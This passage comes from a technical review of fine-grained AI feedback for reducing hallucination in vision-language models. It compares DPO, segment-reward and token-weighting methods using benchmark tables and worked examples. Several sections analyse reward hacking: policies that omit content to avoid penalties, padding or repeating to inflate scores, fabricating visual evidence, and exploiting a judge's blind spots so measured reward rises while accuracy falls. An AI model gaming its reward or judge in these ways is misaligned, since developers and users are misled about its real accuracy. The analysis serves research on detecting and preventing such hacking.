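Without the detector, the rewriter had to find the errors itself, and training on its output achieved little. With the detector, plain DPO brought nearly all of the improvement. Results on another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, followed the same pattern, with a fall on Object HalBench from 36.0% to 14.3% with plain DPO and 11.0% with the weight. (The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 76.3% on Object HalBench, but the LLaVA-1.5 figures amount to 89%.)

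Xiao and colleagues take the gap between 17.0% and 5.3% as evidence for fine-grained feedback. But the coarse run also used a different labeller and probably a different way of producing the preferred answers. The coarse model also mentioned more of the labelled objects (53.6% against about 47%), so part of the gap may come from the fine-grained model saying less.

### Splitting answers into claims

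*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several researchers with RLHF-V, builds preference pairs without rewriting answers. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt with the same settings and different random seeds, so neither vocabulary nor format should reveal which answer in a pair is preferred. With rewritten answers, the rewriter's habits appear only on the preferred side, and the model can learn them as a shallow bias.

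A small language model then splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. An open vision-language model, the labeller, receives the image and each question and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". A claim fails if "no" is more likely. The answer with fewer failed claims becomes the preferred one.

Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt. They also drop pairs in which the preferred answer is very short, until preferred and rejected answers differ in average length by less than one word. They train with plain DPO, then repeat the process with new answers from the updated model, for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Generating new answers each round keeps the data close to what the model currently writes.

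Counting failed claims worked better than using the share of claims that failed. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built from counts, against 83.3% of those built from shares. But a count favours answers that make fewer claims. Since the splitter ignores opinions, replacing facts with remarks about the atmosphere could improve an answer's score, and the length filter wouldn't prevent this. The trained model still stayed useful on the team's own benchmark, where GPT-4 rated its answers above GPT-4V's 22.5% of the time, up from 16.2%.

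### One description through both procedures

Suppose the motorcycle photo also shows a grey car, and the model writes: "A red motorcycle stands at the roadside. A woman is riding it. The car behind it is blue. The sky is clear." The labels below are invented.

| Sentence | Detector's label | Probability of "yes" when checked |
|---|---|---|
| A red motorcycle stands at the roadside. | No error, 0 | 0.95 for the colour, 0.97 for the place |
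| A woman is riding it. | Object, severity 3 | 0.20 |
| The car behind it is blue. | Attribute, severity 1 | 0.35 |
| The sky is clear. | No error, 0 | 0.90 |

In the detect-and-rewrite procedure, the rewriter changes "A woman" to "Nobody" and "blue" to "grey", so the preferred answer corrects both errors. The average severity is (0 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1, which makes the loss identical to that of plain DPO. If the model had got the car right, the average would be 0.75, and the invented rider would count for less than under plain DPO.

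In the split-and-check procedure, two of the five claims fail, so the description scores −2. Another sample reads: "A red motorcycle is parked by the road. A woman is sitting on it. There is a grey car behind it. The sky is clear." Only one of its claims fails, so it scores −1 and becomes the preferred answer. Training on this pair teaches the model that the car is grey, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat the false claim "A woman is sitting on it".

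The model can learn that nobody is on the motorcycle only if one of its samples leaves the rider out. If 5% of samples do, ten samples have a 40% chance of including one. The count also treats the invented rider and the wrong colour as equally bad.

### Fine-grained judging and fine-grained training

A method can have fine-grained judging, where the judge checks parts of an answer separately, without fine-grained training, where the loss treats those parts separately. RLAIF-V counts the verdicts on single claims, but then gives DPO only one preference between two whole answers. HSA-DPO's loss also compares whole answers, but when a rewritten answer keeps most of the original text, the training signal is concentrated on the changed words.

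Fine-grained judging is effective by itself. Using a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model as the labeller, RLAIF-V lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with invented objects from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench. In a human evaluation covering all kinds of hallucination, the share of faulty answers fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Of the labeller's own answers, 53.4% were faulty, so the smaller model became more accurate than its labeller. This is possible because answering one simple question about an image is easier than writing a whole description without mistakes.

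One of Yu and colleagues' experiments kept the form of the training label and changed how the labeller judged:

| Source of the preference labels | Pairs people agreed with (%) | Object HalBench after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one score for the whole answer | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4V, from an existing dataset | 92.3 | 37.9 |

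Scoring whole answers barely improved on the untrained model, while checking each claim removed most of the invented objects. The first two rows both end in whole-answer preferences, so the difference comes from choosing the better answer more reliably, not from telling DPO which words were wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for whole-answer scores also asked about helpfulness. The agreement figures are also generous, since a pair counted as agreed if people thought the preferred answer was at least as good as the other.

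In another experiment, Yu and colleagues used the prompts from the released RLHF-V dataset. After LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the dataset's human corrections, 28.5% of its descriptions contained invented objects. Training on the model's own answers, labelled by LLaVA-NeXT, brought the rate to 10.1%. When the team replaced the preferred answers in those pairs with the human-written ones, the rate rose to 25.7%, although the human text was more accurate. The experiment shows that the source of the answers can matter more than how fine the labels are. It doesn't show that whole-answer labels beat corrections in general, because none of the answers in the RLHF-V dataset came from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

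### Preference pairs of single sentences

In SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues make both judging and training fine-grained. The policy writes a description one sentence at a time, sampling several candidates for each sentence. A parser extracts the objects each candidate mentions, and two object detectors (vision models that search an image for any object named in words) check whether those objects are in the image. An object is labelled real or hallucinated only when the detectors agree.

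A correct sentence and a hallucinated one that follow the same text then form a pair. The correct sentence is added to that text, and the process repeats for the next sentence. The loss is DPO with the earlier sentences treated as part of the prompt. Peng and colleagues point out that this shared text would cancel out of the loss anyway, so the novelty is in the pairs.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 such pairs reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 52.7% to 4.3%. The same number of whole-description pairs reduced it to 10.1%. This fairly direct test of finer training favours sentence-level pairs, although whole-description pairs achieved 88% of the improvement. Peng and colleagues made the rejected descriptions contain as many hallucinations as possible, so they were less like the model's normal output than the rejected sentences were.

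Keeping the preceding text free of errors mattered about as much. The rate was 8.6% when each new sentence followed the model's normal output and 14.3% when it followed a hallucinated sentence. Peng and colleagues attribute this to hallucinations building on each other. They found that removing invented objects from the second sentence of a description made such objects less likely in later sentences.

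The team also tested general ability. On MM-Vet, which covers a range of visual tasks, SENTINEL raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 31.0 to 32.6, while RLAIF-V's model scored 29.9. HSA-DPO lowered the 13B model's MM-Vet score from 36.0 to 33.7. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, RLAIF-V's model fell from 46.9% to 35.4%. These figures come from a team with a competing method, and Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V raised the score on a different test of general ability from 33.3 to 35.4. Whether these methods appear to leave other abilities intact therefore depends on the test.

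### Finer training without finer labels

Some methods change how the loss treats each token without asking anyone to label the tokens. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, add noise to the image and measure how much the policy's raw score for each token drops. If $s_t$ is the drop for token $t$, they compute

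$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the preferred answer} \\ 1.5 - \sigma(s_t) & \text{in the rejected answer} \end{cases}$$

and add $\log(c_t^{\theta}/c_t^{\mathrm{ref}})$ to each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss, where the superscripts refer to the policy and the reference model. The extra term rewards the policy for relying more on the image in both answers. It can't tell true words from false ones, because a blurred shape can be exactly what makes the model write "woman".

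They trained on RLHF-V's pairs without the labels that mark the corrected words. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 61% of its answers before training, 58% after plain DPO and 51% after training with the new loss. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model from 2024, the rates were 29%, 28% and 19%. The new loss left that model with nine fewer hallucinated answers than plain DPO did. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was about 86% before training and after both methods.

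Gu and colleagues also tested RLHF-V's loss, which uses the word-level labels, on the 13B LLaVA. The resulting model reached 79.2% accuracy on AMBER's questions, compared with 83.2% for plain DPO, and the two models' results on MMHal-Bench differed by one answer. Extra weight on the corrected words again gave no clear benefit.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that a model's sensitivity to the image is a poor guide to where it needs training. A model that overlooks a small object shows little sensitivity at the words describing it, so training guided by this sensitivity emphasises what the model already sees well. Their method instead identifies tokens where the model is uncertain because it has failed to connect its prediction to the image.

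Other successors get their finer signal in different ways:

- *TARS* (2025) perturbs tokens during training to find the worst case for each example. It uses 4,800 examples without expert feedback, and the paper reports matching or beating GPT-4o on key hallucination measures.
- *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) edits part of an image and, in one part of its loss, compares only the words that describe the edit. The other part still uses the full response.
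- *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) keeps the whole-answer preference and adds separate terms for the span that contains the answer and for each token.

### Errors in the labels

A policy trained on an AI labeller's output can learn the labeller's mistakes. In RLAIF-V, agreement with humans fell from 96.7% to 90.0% with a smaller labeller, and the rate of invented objects rose from 20.6% to 33.0%. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with object detectors, where using either detector alone led to a rate of 12% to 14% and using both led to 6.6%. In a separate test, the rate was 4.3% when they left out objects on which the detectors disagreed and 10.3% when they counted those objects as real.

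Small error rates per sentence add up over an answer. If a detector is right about 87.3% of sentences and its mistakes are independent, it labels every sentence of a five-sentence answer correctly only about half the time. In detect and rewrite, an error that the detector misses stays in both answers, so it has little effect on the comparison between them. A false alarm does more damage because the rewriter may replace a true statement with a false one. In split and check, either kind of mistake can change the count and reverse the preference.

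*Beyond Seeing* (2026) notes that a rewritten answer can keep the original hallucination, introduce another or lose useful information. It uses outside models to check published preference pairs, repair the preferred answers that fail and check them again. But none of the trained variants with a valid POPE score beat the base model on that test, which suggests that cleaning the pairs isn't always enough.

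Labellers also cover some kinds of error better than others. SENTINEL's detectors check only whether objects exist, and on AMBER's questions the trained 7B model gained 6.3 points on existence but only 1.0 on actions. HSA-DPO also labels relationships, yet it brought little improvement on relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their preference data contained few such errors and that these are harder to fix. *HalluScope* (2026) argues that most detectors locate faulty text but give little information about the type of error or its cause, which leaves a rewriter with little guidance. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) points out that most tests of locating hallucinated words use short descriptions from a few domains, so accuracy on long answers is also uncertain.

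A labeller related to the policy may miss the same errors the policy makes. In the extreme case, a model labels its own answers, as Yu and colleagues tried with the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM. Training on these labels reduced the share of answers that people judged to contain any hallucination from 52.7% to 35.6%. A model can therefore catch many of its own mistakes when asked about them one at a time. But if it wrongly writes that a woman is riding the motorcycle and also answers "yes" when asked, the error goes undetected, and more samples or rounds of training won't expose it.

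The remaining 35.6% may include many such errors, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many. A developer could estimate this by having people check a sample of the claims that the labeller accepted, especially those that appear in every answer to the same prompt. These claims never distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one, so the preference data contain almost no signal against them.

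## Rewarding each segment during reinforcement learning

AI labels can also serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, a judge checks each segment, and the policy receives a positive or negative reward at the end of that segment. The feedback therefore always applies to the policy's current answers, but training can also reinforce errors that the judge overlooks.

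### Separate rewards for separate faults

The approach comes from text-only models. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained one reward model for each kind of fault. Their main task was to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked facts that were wrong or unverifiable, and noted missing information. One reward model then scored relevance for every sub-sentence, another scored facts for every sentence, and a third scored the completeness of the whole answer. The reward for token $t$ is

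$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $K$ is the number of reward models, $L_k$ the number of segments that model $k$ scores, $w_k$ its weight and $R_k$ its score for segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)$ is 1 at the last token of that segment and 0 elsewhere. The final term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, and PPO stays the same.

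On 200 test questions, annotators rated the resulting answers better than those of ordinary RLHF 30.5% of the time and worse 24.5% of the time; the rest were ties. This advantage is modest, and part of it may come from clearer labels. The completeness model correctly predicted human comparisons of completeness 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary reward model correctly predicted overall preferences 57.2% of the time.

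A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the placement of the reward alone. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a public toxicity detector to compute the reward. One version rewarded the finished text based on its toxicity score. The other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the score of the text so far. Both versions give a text the same total reward, apart from a constant. Toxicity fell to 0.081 with sentence rewards, compared with 0.130 with the single reward, and the text was also more fluent. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and a detector can recognise toxic words without an image.

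### How FGAIF scores an image description

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, applied the idea to vision-language models and replaced the human annotators with AI models. The procedure has six steps:

1. A LLaVA model with seven billion parameters describes 3,500 photographs from the COCO collection, and a program splits each description into sub-sentences.
2. ChatGPT breaks each sub-sentence into atomic facts, the smallest statements that a judge can check separately, and sorts them into objects, attributes and relations. It also resolves pronouns, so "A woman is riding it" becomes "There is a woman" and "A woman is riding a motorcycle".
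3. LLaVA 1.5 receives the image with one fact at a time and decides whether they agree.
4. For each of the three error types, a sub-sentence gets the label 1 if any fact of that type fails and 0 if all pass. A third label covers sub-sentences with no such facts.
5. Three reward models, one for each type, learn to predict these labels at the last token of each sub-sentence.
6. PPO trains the policy on 14,000 images, with the three reward models scoring its descriptions.

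The reward in the last step is a sum of penalties:

$$r_t = -\sum_{l\in\{\mathrm{obj},\,\mathrm{att},\,\mathrm{rel}\}}\;\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(t=T_i)\,w_l\, r_l^i$$

where $T_i$ is the last token of sub-sentence $i$, $r_l^i$ is the output of the reward model for error type $l$, and $w_l$ is its weight.

This example uses the earlier description of the riderless motorcycle and the grey car, with all weights set to 1 and a penalty of 1 for each predicted error. The invented rider incurs a penalty of 2 because both the object and the relation are wrong, and the wrong colour incurs a penalty of 1. The last two columns show the reward still to come when the policy begins each sentence, first with a single score of −3 at the end and then with FGAIF's penalties.

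| Sentence | Penalty | Still to come, one final score | Still to come, segment penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red motorcycle stands at the roadside. | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| A woman is riding it. | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| The car behind it is blue. | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| The sky is clear. | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With PPO's discount and smoothing factors set to 1, a reward at the end of a segment also affects earlier segments, because a token's advantage depends on all the reward still to come. The true last sentence therefore isn't penalised for earlier errors, but the true first sentence is still followed by a total reward of −3, as it would be with a single score. The value model has to correct for this. Penalising earlier text for later errors makes some sense, since an invented object early in a description can lead to more inventions later, as Peng and colleagues found.

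### What FGAIF's comparison with coarse feedback tests

On MMHal-Bench, the trained model scored 3.09 and hallucinated in 36% of its answers, compared with 2.04 and 68% for LLaVA-RLHF at the same size. In a more direct test, Jing and Du replaced the three reward models with one coarse reward model that had also learned from AI labels. The table's last column gives the share of descriptions of 1,000 COCO images that mention an object not in the image.

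| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Descriptions with invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 67 | 7.0 |
| One coarse reward model | 2.41 | 60 | 7.0 |
| No object model | 2.31 | 56 | 6.8 |
| No attribute model | 2.56 | 45 | 6.3 |
| No relation model | 2.64 | 44 | 6.4 |
| All three models | 3.09 | 36 | 6.2 |

Ignoring sampling error on 96 questions, the fall from 60% to 36% is the largest difference between coarse and fine-grained rewards in this line of work. But the two versions differ in the size of the scored unit, the kinds of error they separate and the number of reward models. The version without the object model still penalises individual sub-sentences and still has two reward models, yet it hallucinated in 56% of answers and scored slightly lower than the coarse version. Scoring small units is therefore not enough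 if the reward leaves out an important kind of error. A cleaner test would train one reward model on all three kinds of error and change only whether it scores each sub-sentence or the whole answer.

The last column hardly changes. Even without reinforcement learning, only 7.0% of descriptions had an invented object, compared with 22.0% for the original LLaVA, so most of that improvement came from the better starting model. The shared starting model may also explain why FGAIF's descriptions averaged only 60 in length, against 216 for the original LLaVA. FGAIF could have learned to avoid penalties by leaving things out, but LLaVA-RLHF's descriptions averaged 59 without any penalties on sub-sentences. Jing and Du point out that their description metrics measure only the accuracy of what a model mentions and favour short answers. But GPT-4 rated FGAIF's detailed descriptions well above LLaVA-RLHF's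 (93.6 against 79.0), so they had probably not lost much content.

### Lowering the advantage of hallucinated words

A fine-grained judge can also adjust how strongly the ordinary score for the whole answer acts on each token. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a judge called PERCEVAL, which compares each claim in an answer with the image and returns the exact strings that contain perceptual errors.

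To train the judge, they collected answers from an open Qwen2.5-VL model, mostly to questions about finding small objects in large images. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the answers step by step, and smaller Qwen models learned to reproduce the checks. During GRPO, a program finds the returned strings in the policy's answer and marks their tokens. The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ then becomes

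$$\hat A'_{i,t} = \hat A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

where $\hat A_i$ is GRPO's usual advantage for the answer, $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.1$, a hallucinated phrase in an answer with an advantage of +1 gets +0.9. In an answer with an advantage of −1 it gets −1.1.

Because $\alpha$ is at most 1, this correction can never turn a positive advantage negative. Training therefore still reinforces a hallucination in the reasoning behind a correct answer, though 10% less than the words around it. If every answer in the group earns the same score, all the advantages are zero and the judge has no effect.

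On V*, a visual search test with 191 images, the correction raised accuracy over plain GRPO from 80.1% to 83.2% for a three-billion-parameter model and from 84.3% to 86.4% for a seven-billion-parameter one, gains of six and four images. Both models also improved by about three points on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, even though Min and colleagues applied the judge only to perception questions. The larger model lost 0.7 points on reading charts. Raising the penalty to $\alpha = 0.3$ lowered the smaller model's V* accuracy to 78.5%, below plain GRPO. The suggested reason is that the marked strings contain articles, prepositions and other harmless words, which are penalised too.

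The judge can also be used after training, by cutting an answer off before the first string it flags and letting the model continue from there. With four attempts, this method scored 88.0% on V*, compared with 85.3% for a majority vote among four answers.

### What a stable curve can show

Min and colleagues tested for reward hacking by plotting the share of the policy's answers in which PERCEVAL found a hallucination. The share fell early in training and then levelled off. They argue that a continuous fall would have meant the policy was learning to deceive PERCEVAL, and that the stable rate therefore shows real improvement without significant hacking.

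The curve shows that training responded to the penalty and that the policy didn't learn to escape detection altogether. It can't show more than that, because PERCEVAL supplies both the penalty and the measurements in the curve. Suppose that throughout the later part of training, 30% of answers contain an error PERCEVAL catches, while the share containing only errors it misses grows from 10% to 30%. The curve would stay flat at 30% while the true error rate rose from 40% to 60%. A flat curve could also mean that the penalty was too weak to change much more, or that the policy was making fewer claims about the image. A continuous fall might reflect only continued learning.

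Telling these cases apart requires an independent measure, such as having people check a sample of answers from several points along the curve. The benchmark results are better evidence because they compare final answers with known solutions. They make severe hacking unlikely but don't show whether the reasoning became more faithful to the image.

### Why penalties alone favour silence

FGAIF's reward has no positive terms. If a claim is false with probability $p$ and the reward subtracts $w$ for each false claim, adding the claim changes the expected reward by $-pw$. This is negative unless the claim is certain to be true, so a description with no claims maximises the expected reward. In practice, the penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far the policy moves in that direction, but the reward always favours making fewer claims.

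A bonus $b$ for each true claim changes the balance. The claim now adds $(1-p)b - pw$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p < \frac{b}{b+w}$$

With a bonus of 1 for a true claim and a penalty of 2 for a false one, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being false is below one third. The earlier example of overlong descriptions used the same values, so training with a judge that could distinguish true sentences from false ones would lead that policy to stop after five sentences.

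The ratio of bonus to penalty therefore determines how sure the model should be before it makes a claim. A developer of a tool that reads medical scans might want a large penalty, while someone who needs descriptions for image search might prefer a smaller one. Scoring the share of claims that are true, instead of adding up bonuses and penalties, does not avoid this choice, because a description with a single safe claim usually scores highest.

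### Models that learned to say less

*Beyond Saying Less* reports this happening to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training data were 5,000 COCO images, each labelled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. When the reward for a whole answer penalised only the share of invented objects, that share fell to 4%, but the model also mentioned far fewer of the objects that were there. In a separate test, a language model counted the individual facts in detailed descriptions. The original model averaged 41.6 facts per description, compared with 31.7 after training with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These methods scored whole answers, so the incentive to omit things arises not just with segment rewards but wherever a reward penalises errors without rewarding true statements enough.

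Putting coverage into the whole-answer score led to the opposite failure. The model mentioned more of the objects present, but the share of invented ones rose to 17%. The paper's own method, SCAPO, scores each sub-sentence separately:

- −1 if it mentions any object that isn't in the image
- +1 if it mentions at least one real object for the first time and no false ones
- 0 if it only repeats real objects from earlier in the answer
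- −0.1 if it mentions no object on the list

Every token in the sub-sentence takes this score as its advantage, and the score doesn't affect the advantages of tokens in other sub-sentences. This solves the problem of the true first sentence in the table above, but it ignores how an early error can cause later ones.

Measured with the 160 labels, the share of invented objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. On AMBER, which has its own images and labels, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, but the share of invented objects barely changed (4.9% before, 4.8% after). One possible reason is that the bonus and penalty are the same size, so naming a new object raises the expected reward whenever the object is more likely than not to be there, which is a lenient standard.

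### Holding coverage and length in place

*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps one reward for the whole answer but compares the answer with what the model could do before training. The starting model first describes each image once. Let $C^0$ be the share of the labelled objects it mentions and $C$ the share in a new answer. If $C$ is lower, the accuracy reward shrinks by the relative loss, $(C^0-C)/C^0$. If the starting model mentioned six of eight objects and the new answer mentions three, the loss is one half, so even a perfectly accurate answer receives half of its accuracy reward. A separate term rewards mentioning objects the starting model missed.

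A quality gate also multiplies the whole reward by a factor that penalises very short or repetitive answers. The length penalty applies only below 35% of the starting model's word count. If the starting model wrote 100 words, a 35-word answer loses no reward for length, but a 20-word answer keeps only about a third of its reward.

Li and colleagues removed these parts one at a time when training Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives their results on AMBER.

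| Reward | Mentioned objects not in the image (%) | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| Full method | 3.9 | 36.7 | 76.2 |
| No quality gate | 1.7 | 6.8 | 58.0 |
| No coverage term | 4.1 | 35.3 | 62.3 |
| Accuracy reward not tied to coverage | 4.1 | 37.5 | 69.8 |
| No hallucination term | 5.6 | 49.5 | 77.2 |
| Same weight on every token | 7.2 | 46.4 | 71.5 |

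The version without the quality gate had by far the best hallucination figures, but its answers were extremely short and had little useful content, even though the reward still contained both coverage terms. A benchmark score can completely fail to reflect this degeneration. On THRONE, which tests whether long answers affirm the right objects, the degenerate version slightly outscored the full method on one of the two reported scores (82.9 against 82.3). That score gives more weight to accuracy than to completeness.

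The bottom row concerns credit assignment. Li and colleagues compare the probability the policy gives each token normally with the probability it gives when the prompt also contains the image's object labels and human-written captions. If this extra text makes "woman" less likely, the word probably has little support in the image. Let $a_{i,t}$ be the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, limited to a fixed range and measured relative to the answer's average. The token's weight is

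$$w_{i,t} = e^{\,s_i a_{i,t}}$$

and it multiplies the answer's advantage. The sign $s_i$ is +1 if the answer beats the group average both overall and on hallucination, −1 if it is below average on both, and 0 if the two disagree, which leaves all weights equal. In a good answer, well-supported words therefore get more of the credit. In a bad answer they get less of the blame, so training can punish "A woman is riding it" without equally discouraging "A motorcycle stands at the roadside".

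With the same reward for whole answers, these weights lowered the share of invented objects from 7.2% to 3.9% and raised coverage from 71.5% to 76.2%. The share of invented objects also fell for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 6.3% to 4.7%, and for Google's Gemma 3, from 6.6% to 5.2%. This is better evidence for token-level credit than FGAIF's comparison, because the reward stayed fixed. However, the weights draw on captions that the reward never uses, so the gains may also reflect that extra information. When the weights were applied only to good answers, the model hallucinated in 47.9% of answers, about as often as with no weights, so much of the benefit came from weighting the tokens in bad answers.

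Other recent work on captions also pairs accuracy with completeness. *BalCapRL* (2026) breaks a caption into single claims and measures both the share of claims that are correct and how much of a reference caption they cover. A claim counts as correct only if a model can verify it from the image and a person could physically point to what it describes, so remarks about a peaceful mood earn nothing. *CCCaption* (2026) combines rewards for completeness and correctness, and lists overly long descriptions and severe hallucination among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

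### Padding, repetition and the size of a segment

A reward that doesn't penalise extra words encourages padding. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a multimodal model to list the emotions a person shows. Its metric ignores synonyms, so extra words never lowered the score and sometimes matched another correct emotion. The model began to produce long lists. To discourage this, the paper multiplies the reward by a factor that falls once the list is longer than the correct one. For a list of twelve words where three were correct, the three versions of this factor leave 10%, 25% or 44% of the reward.

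Repetition is an old way to exploit a reward. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) notes that models could exploit SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human captions, because it allowed duplicates. SCAPO closes this loophole by scoring repeated objects as zero. When a variant gave them the full bonus, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.3% to 37.5%, a difference of only four answers.

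A reward model that scores very small units can still reward repetition. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) gives an example of a text with repeated sentences. A reward model that scored single tokens still gave high scores within the repeated sentences, while one that scored longer, meaningful segments gave them consistently low scores. This is one example from text-only training, but the paper's explanation is plausible: a token is often only part of a word, and too small to judge as redundant.

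The way a response is divided into segments can affect its reward. In the question-answering work by Wu and colleagues, each relevant sub-sentence earns +1, and commas and semicolons mark where one ends, so a policy could earn more by breaking a relevant sentence into three clauses without adding any information. FGAIF's rule creates the opposite incentive, to put several invented objects in one sub-sentence, because the label is the same however many there are. "A woman with a child and a dog is riding it" incurs no larger object penalty than "A woman is riding it". Counting separate claims removes both incentives if the program that splits the text into claims is reliable.

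### Errors that the judge misses

So far the judge has been right about each claim. Real judges are not, and the policy responds only to what they flag. If the judge flags a claim with probability $q$, the claim adds

$$(1-q)\,b - q\,w = b - (b+w)\,q$$

to the expected reward. It pays if $q$ is below $b/(b+w)$, whatever the truth of the claim.

Suppose a judge misses 60% of errors about colour and never flags a true claim, and the policy receives a bonus of 1 for each unflagged claim and a penalty of 2 for each flagged one. If the policy guesses colours and half of its guesses are wrong, the judge flags 40% of that half, so $q = 0.2$ and each guess adds an average of $1 - 3\times 0.2 = +0.4$ to the measured reward. With a perfect judge, each guess would add $0.5\times 1 - 0.5\times 2 = -0.5$. Training will therefore encourage the policy to mention more colours, and the average reward will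 rise as the descriptions get worse. At this miss rate, guessing raises the measured reward as long as fewer than 83% of the guesses are wrong. If the judge missed more than two thirds of colour errors, even claims that are always false would raise it.

False alarms, by contrast, teach the policy to leave out true claims. With the same bonus and penalty, this happens for any kind of true claim that the judge flags more than a third of the time, which probably includes claims about small or half-hidden objects. A judge that flagged accurate segments as often as GPT-4V did in Xiao and colleagues' test would teach the policy to omit things it identifies correctly.

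Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case, a judge that misses every error of one kind. They trained without the reward model for facts but used it afterwards to score the results. The share of sentences it accepted fell from 73.5% before reinforcement learning to 64.0% after training on the other two rewards. The policy had learned to answer directly without consulting the passages, which led to many hallucinations. Training without the relevance model nearly doubled the length of the answers, because the policy copied large parts of the passages to score well on completeness. The omitted reward model played no part in each run, so its scores are a fair check on the results.

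*Beyond Saying Less* gives a milder example. It also trained a model with COCO's original object labels, which are sparser. Coverage of the objects in that set rose from 64.3% to 78.8%, but coverage of the larger list of 160 objects rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The policy had learned mainly to name the objects that the judge could count. Even the larger list covers only whether objects exist, so "The car behind it is blue" would earn the full bonus even if the car were grey. This doesn't seem to have made the model hallucinate more overall, since its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, which includes questions about attributes, fell from 39.6% to 33.3%.

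Developers can respond by raising the penalty. In the colour example, a penalty above 4 makes guessing lower the policy's reward on average. But the penalty applies to every claim, and at 4 the policy would gain nothing on average from claims that are false 20% of the time and checked perfectly, such as those in the first five sentences of the long descriptions. Separate penalties for each kind of error, as in FGAIF, let a developer raise only the one for colours.

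Improving the judge avoids this trade-off. If it missed 30% of colour errors instead of 60%, each guess would add −0.05, removing the incentive to guess. The miss rate has to be measured on the policy's current answers, because training shifts the policy towards errors the judge misses. FGAIF labels descriptions from the starting model and trains its reward models on them once, before PPO begins. Repeating the labelling partway through PPO would expose new weaknesses in those reward models, but not errors that LLaVA 1.5, which supplies the labels, cannot detect in the image.

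## Keeping the reward tied to the image

Even when a reward model or policy receives the image, it can learn during training what kind of text people tend to prefer and largely ignore the picture. Dividing answers into smaller segments doesn't necessarily fix this, because a model can learn that certain phrases are usually wrong as easily as it learns that certain whole answers are.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a primary pattern in which vision-language models guess from language and build plausible reasoning on invented visual details. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that answers a question about a chart correctly but fabricates the evidence. Wang and colleagues also describe models that exploit the metric when asked to locate an object, for instance by drawing a box around the whole image.

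### How the text can give a correction away

One correction changes "A woman is riding it" to "Nobody is riding it". Vision-language models tend to invent objects typical of a scene, so the faulty sentence often names a typical object and the corrected one often doesn't. A reward model could learn to prefer whichever answer names fewer typical objects, and it would be right about most such pairs without using the image.

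The way annotators make corrections adds to the problem, because they change only what is wrong. If the photo does show a rider, the sentence about the rider stays in both answers and hardly affects training. Suppose a model mentions a rider in 120 descriptions and is right in 100 of them. The only pairs that differ about riders are the 20 in which it is wrong. All 20 favour the answer without a rider, so a reward model trained on them could penalise any mention of a rider, even a correct one.

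Adding a second image removes this clue. If the data also include a photo of a woman on the motorcycle, with the same two sentences and the opposite label, any rule based on the text alone gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.

### Training DPO with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether DPO depends on the image at all. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 whole-answer preference pairs from the public Silkie dataset. They then repeated the training with every image removed. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images was, if anything, slightly ahead.

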